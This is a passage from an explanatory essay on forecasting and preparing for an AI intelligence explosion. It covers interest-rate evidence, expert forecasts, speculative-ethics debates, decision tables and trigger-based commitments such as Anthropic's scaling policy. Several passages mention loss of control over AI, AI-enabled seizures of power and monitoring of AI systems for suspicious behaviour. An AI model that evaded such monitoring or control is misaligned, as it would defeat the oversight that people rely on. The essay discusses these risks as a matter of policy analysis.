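| Ordinary growth | 3% |
| 5% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 3.4% |
| 20% chance of the same jump | 4.6% |
| 20% chance of human extinction | 5.2% |

The rates in the middle rows are lower than a plain average would be, because investors care most about what the bond pays if they have not become rich.

In 2025, ten-year US government bonds protected against inflation yielded roughly 2% a year, up from about −1% in 2021. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, so the increase does not necessarily mean that investors became more confident about AI. A yield of 2% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that growth has a 20% chance of exploding within ten years. But it is almost no help in judging whether investors see a 5% chance, because other influences on interest rates could easily hide an effect of 0.4 percentage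 points.

The argument also depends on investors expecting to share in the growth. If they thought AI would make its owners rich and destroy their own wages, they might save more, which would push rates down. Even a trader who is sure rates are too low may have to wait years to be proved right, and few can afford to bet enough to move the market. On the other hand, AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which could raise rates even if nobody expected a singularity.

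Low rates are therefore some, but not strong, evidence against radical change before the bonds mature. Carlsmith says the expectations of markets and academic economists have made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Low rates also do not show which step investors doubt. Investors might expect AI to take over AI research and still think, like Jones, that weak links would hold back the economy.

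### What recent forecasts are forecasts of

Published forecasts about AI often concern different steps of the chain, have different deadlines or depend on different conditions. METR specified its question unusually carefully in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (August 2025), mentioned earlier. It asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten superforecasters.

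METR also asked the experts and superforecasters what they would predict if AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median estimate barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

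The two groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. Their main disagreement was therefore about P(B|A) rather than P(A), though with only 18 participants the results are suggestive.

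Jack Clark put a probability on an earlier step, the arrival of an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gave a probability of at least 60% that such a system would exist by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gave 30% for 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself.

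Clark helped found a company that would profit from such a system, although he calls his conclusion reluctant. His forecast does not imply that companies will hand over their research by 2028, or that progress will then keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could lead companies to keep employing people even after AI can do the research equally well at the same cost.

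The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of his colleagues gives it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered these from the 70% and nearly 90% produced by the group's model, which he thought was too confident.

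These forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown, so an unconditional probability has to account for the chance of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the 60% probability for 2030 to 20%. The overall probability would then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 48%.

Some percentages in headlines are not probabilities. METR summarises a simple model that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 as predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The 99% is the share of the work that AI would do, not the chance that AI will reach that share.

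A broader panel expected slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years works out to about 6% a year.

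| Forecaster | Event and deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | Threefold faster growth of effective compute for two years, before 2029 | 20% | None |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | The same | 8% | None |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor without people, by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | None |
| A member of the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, by January 2030 | 60% | Development as fast as technically feasible |
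| Experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues | AI solves or greatly helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2040 | 60% | None |

To estimate the chance that automated research leads to much faster progress, we can multiply Clark's 60% by the probability of an acceleration if AI can replace researchers, which the METR experts put above 50%. That gives more than 30%, but only for someone who agrees with Clark about the first step and with the experts about the second, and who allows enough time after 2028 for the acceleration to happen. Multiplying Clark's 60% by the experts' 20% would give 12%, which is too low because the 20% already includes their doubts about whether AI will be able to do the research, and the product would count those doubts twice.

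## Whether and how to plan for an event that may not happen

Forecasters may still disagree about the probability of an intelligence explosion when one begins, if one ever does. Governments and AI companies have to decide before then how much to prepare. Some philosophers think even debating such remote possibilities is a mistake.

### Nordmann, Roache and the missing "if"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann criticises how ethicists discuss technologies that do not exist yet. He was writing about human enhancement and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He says these arguments typically begin with "if this becomes possible" and end with "then we must act now", and by the end people have forgotten that the "if" was doubtful.

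In one of his examples, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the shortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts today's research is already complicit in murder, however unlikely that research is to succeed.

Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, for instance, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also criticises Bostrom for writing in 2006 that anyone who expects no human-level AI by 2050 is making "a big assumption". Nordmann thinks this reverses the burden of proof. With global warming, he says, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than beginning with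 the ethics of life under water.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance. She argued that ethicists should focus where they can do the most good, which is not always on the most likely or most immediate problem. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is improbable. De Jong (2025) describes the underlying dilemma in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*. Nobody knows enough about a technology to judge it early on, and it is hard to change later.

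Nordmann is right that a conditional claim justifies action only if someone also shows that the condition is likely enough. He is also right that speculation can crowd out better questions. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, think the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines consume the world, probably drew ethicists' attention away from whether nanomaterials are toxic.

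But King and colleagues also describe a case that favours Roache, because it shows that preparation can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong about the date. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Genetic medicine arrived much more slowly than its leaders predicted, yet the early work still helped lawmakers and professional bodies write suitable rules.

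It is also hard to tell in advance which forecasts are incredible. Nordmann ridiculed a projection that brain implants, which then transmitted about five letters a minute, might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The projection was too optimistic, but it was not absurd. In 2023, two teams reported in *Nature* that their implants had turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

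Nordmann suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether somebody is already funding research based on it. AI that does AI research now passes this test easily, since OpenAI has set a target date for it. The rest of the hypothesis, that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, is still the kind of "if" he warned about.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

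In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but said that a good planner should always consider alternatives.

He began with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software. Ever larger automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, and manufacturers stop improving them even though further improvement is physically possible. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

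Vinge then described three ways history could continue. In one, countries return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which he thought could plausibly destroy civilisation. In the "Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the "Wheel of Time", which he found much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

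Planners should therefore not assume that a world without a singularity would be safe. If advanced AI could help prevent wars or pandemics, holding it back would also lead to deaths.

The failure Vinge described now looks unlikely, because AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies and demand for chips is very high. If there is no intelligence explosion, it will more likely be because gains shrink or compute runs short after AI has already taken over much of the research. People would then still have to deal with very capable AI, so much of their preparation would be useful.

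### Two states and three policies

A table with invented numbers can show how the best policy depends on the probability of an explosion. Suppose an unprepared society would lose 100 units in an explosion. Light preparation takes 1 unit and prevents half of that loss, while heavy restriction of AI development takes 10 units and prevents 80% of it.

| Policy | Loss if no explosion | Loss if explosion | Expected loss at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
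|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Prepare cheaply | 1 | 51 | 1.5 | 6 | 26 |
| Restrict heavily | 10 | 30 | 10.2 | 12 | 20 |

A more expensive policy is worthwhile if the probability of the event is greater than the policy's extra cost divided by the extra harm it would prevent. Preparation costs 1 unit more than ignoring the problem and would prevent 50 units of harm, so it is better above 1/50, or 2%. Restriction costs 9 units more than preparation and would prevent another 30 units of harm, so it becomes the best policy above 9/30, or 30%. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 25% can therefore agree to prepare.

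This agreement depends on preparation being effective. If preparation prevented only 5 units of harm instead of 50, it would never be the best policy. Ignoring the problem would be better at probabilities below 12.5%, and restricting AI heavily would be better above that.

The case for restriction depends just as much on its cost. If restriction cost 40 units instead of 10, it would be worse than preparation even if an explosion were certain. The table also leaves out the benefits of an explosion. If restriction meant losing cures and wealth worth another 25 units whenever an explosion would otherwise have happened, cheap preparation would again be better at every probability above 2%.

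### When a tiny probability should not decide

If the possible harm were ten times as large and every policy still prevented the same share of it, both thresholds would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.2% and 3%. If the harm were unlimited, even the smallest probability would justify heavy restriction. Many philosophers think an argument that reaches this conclusion has gone wrong somewhere.

Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

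One reason to refuse the mugger is that Pascal has no evidence for his tiny probability. He could just as easily imagine that the mugger will reward him for keeping the wallet, and he has no way to tell which is more likely. A tiny probability should not determine a decision if it is only a guess, or if nobody can tell whether the proposed action would raise or lower it.

The small chance of catastrophic warming is a different case, because the physical mechanism is well established and cutting emissions clearly reduces the risk. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this chance could matter more in a cost-benefit analysis than the more likely outcomes.

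Most current estimates give an intelligence explosion more than a tiny probability. Even the 8% that METR's superforecasters gave for a large acceleration before 2029 is well above the 2% at which preparation is worthwhile in the example. There is also evidence for the mechanism, though it is uncertain.

For human extinction, the answer depends on whose estimate one accepts. A law that cut the chance from 5% to 4.9% would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. But Thorstad puts the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%. Even if that catastrophe killed everyone, the average toll would be about 1,600 deaths, far fewer than malaria causes in a week. Someone who accepts his estimate would need to count enormous numbers of possible future people to make this risk a priority, and that argument does resemble the mugger's.

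It is also unclear whether some proposed actions would lower the risk. A careful company that stops its research, for instance, might prevent a disaster or might leave less careful rivals in the lead. Better monitoring of AI companies is easier to defend because it is much less likely to make the outcome worse.

### Steps that are useful either way

People who disagree about the singularity can still agree on measures that would help even if it never happens. Vinge recommended research into longer healthy lives, partly because people who expected to live 500 years would care more about the distant future. He also wanted spaceflight to become at least ten times cheaper, so that people could found self-sufficient settlements that would survive a disaster on Earth.

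Cryptography provides a recent example. In 2024, the United States published new encryption standards to protect data against large quantum computers, which nobody had yet built. Although the standards were written to prepare for a different event, they were ready when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in older cryptography in December 2026.

Better information can also be worth paying for. In the example above, if an explosion has a 20% chance, the best policy is cheap preparation, with an expected loss of 11 units. If people could find out in advance whether an explosion was coming, they would restrict AI heavily only if one was, and otherwise do nothing. Their expected loss would be 20% of 30, or 6 units, so the information would be worth up to 5 units, five times the cost of the preparation.

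### Commitments that take effect on a trigger

Governments and companies cannot predict the future perfectly, but they can prepare cheaply now and promise to restrict AI if warning signs appear. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, similarly recommended planning for several futures and watching for symptoms of each, instead of "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

The next table uses the same invented costs, a 20% chance of an explosion, and the assumption that cheap preparation adds no protection once the restrictions are in force.

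| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Prepare, with no trigger | 11 |
| Prepare, and restrict on a perfect trigger | 7 |
| The same, but the trigger misses half of explosions | 9 |
| The same, and it also gives a false alarm in a fifth of the cases without an explosion | 10.6 |

A trigger that misses half of intelligence explosions and often gives false alarms is hardly better than none. False alarms matter less when the response causes little disruption, so weak evidence can reasonably trigger more monitoring, but a long pause needs much stronger evidence.

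Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second way also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues.

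A doubled rate means one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. For example, if better algorithms and more hardware together normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, at the doubled rate they would multiply it by about 81. Doubling the rate is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and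 the filing was about the expected trend.

A trigger based on expectations is less likely to fire too late, because by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the company did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

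Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and will submit its risk reports to outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as safeguards that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but does not commit to adopting them on its own.

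Anthropic promises to delay development in one situation. If it has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors is hard to satisfy while OpenAI is also trying to automate its research.

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company made the change in February 2026, nine months before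 it declared the research threshold met. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one company could let a less careful one take the lead. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when keeping it would hurt the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as a refusal to slow down alone, and notes that the company considers recursive self-improvement essential to keeping up with rivals. A trigger would be much more reliable if it bound all the leading companies and an outside party decided when its conditions had been met.

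### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They propose three priorities.

Under one proposal, companies would report standard figures on their automated research, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies, as government inspectors already do at American nuclear plants. This proposal is the easiest to justify, because it costs relatively little and would help both sides of the debate test their views. Auditors can miss things, and companies have commercial secrets to protect, but neither is a good reason not to collect data.

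*Steering and constraining an explosion.* Governments could set safety conditions for continued development or limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research at data centres and to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues also suggest rewarding useful applications, such as treatments for neglected diseases. Some of these measures, especially limits on capability, would be expensive if no explosion came. Governments can keep the cost low by developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them.

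Governments could help society adapt by writing emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI. They could also give courts and citizens AI tools to detect illegal uses of AI by officials, and fund better medical defences against biological attacks. Most of these measures would be valuable even if AI kept improving at its present pace.

### Problems that cannot wait for AI's help

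MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to raise many separate challenges, including the moral status of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They reject the "all or nothing" view that people need only make sure the first superintelligent system is aligned, and can then leave the rest to it. That view may make work on other hard problems seem wasteful now, because such a system could soon solve them.

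Some problems will arise before trustworthy superintelligence exists. An AI system that is good at biology but not superintelligent could help a terrorist, and a small group might use AI to seize power before anybody has a system wise enough to advise against it. People also need to solve alignment before they can safely rely on the AI's answers.

Other problems may become harder to solve with time. Countries might agree to share the wealth from advanced AI while none of them knows who will lead, but once one country has taken the lead, it would have much less reason to agree. A superintelligent adviser could draft a perfect treaty and still be unable to persuade that country to accept it.

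A problem can wait if it will do little harm in the meantime and the options will still be open later. Most open questions in mathematics and many in medicine meet these conditions, although any delay in medicine harms patients. People can also make waiting safer by giving courts, legislatures and the public early access to good AI advice, rather than limiting it to the companies that build AI.

### The cost of preparing for nothing

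Heavy restrictions on AI would delay its benefits whether or not an intelligence explosion was possible. If new AI-designed treatments would save 500,000 lives a year, and restrictions delayed them by two years, a million people would die who could have been saved. A rule that applied only to automated AI research would probably do less harm than one that also covered medical uses, though it would still slow the arrival of better medical AI.

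Emergency powers can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. Data centre monitoring might give officials access to trade secrets or private data. Lawmakers can limit these dangers by giving emergency powers an expiry date and letting courts review their use, but a government may find reasons to renew powers it wants to keep.

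Planning could also lead people to neglect present harms, which was Nordmann's worry. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this concern in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Public concern about AI therefore seems less scarce than Nordmann assumed. However, the experiments did not measure how regulators use their time or how funders spend their money, and that time and money are much more likely to run short.
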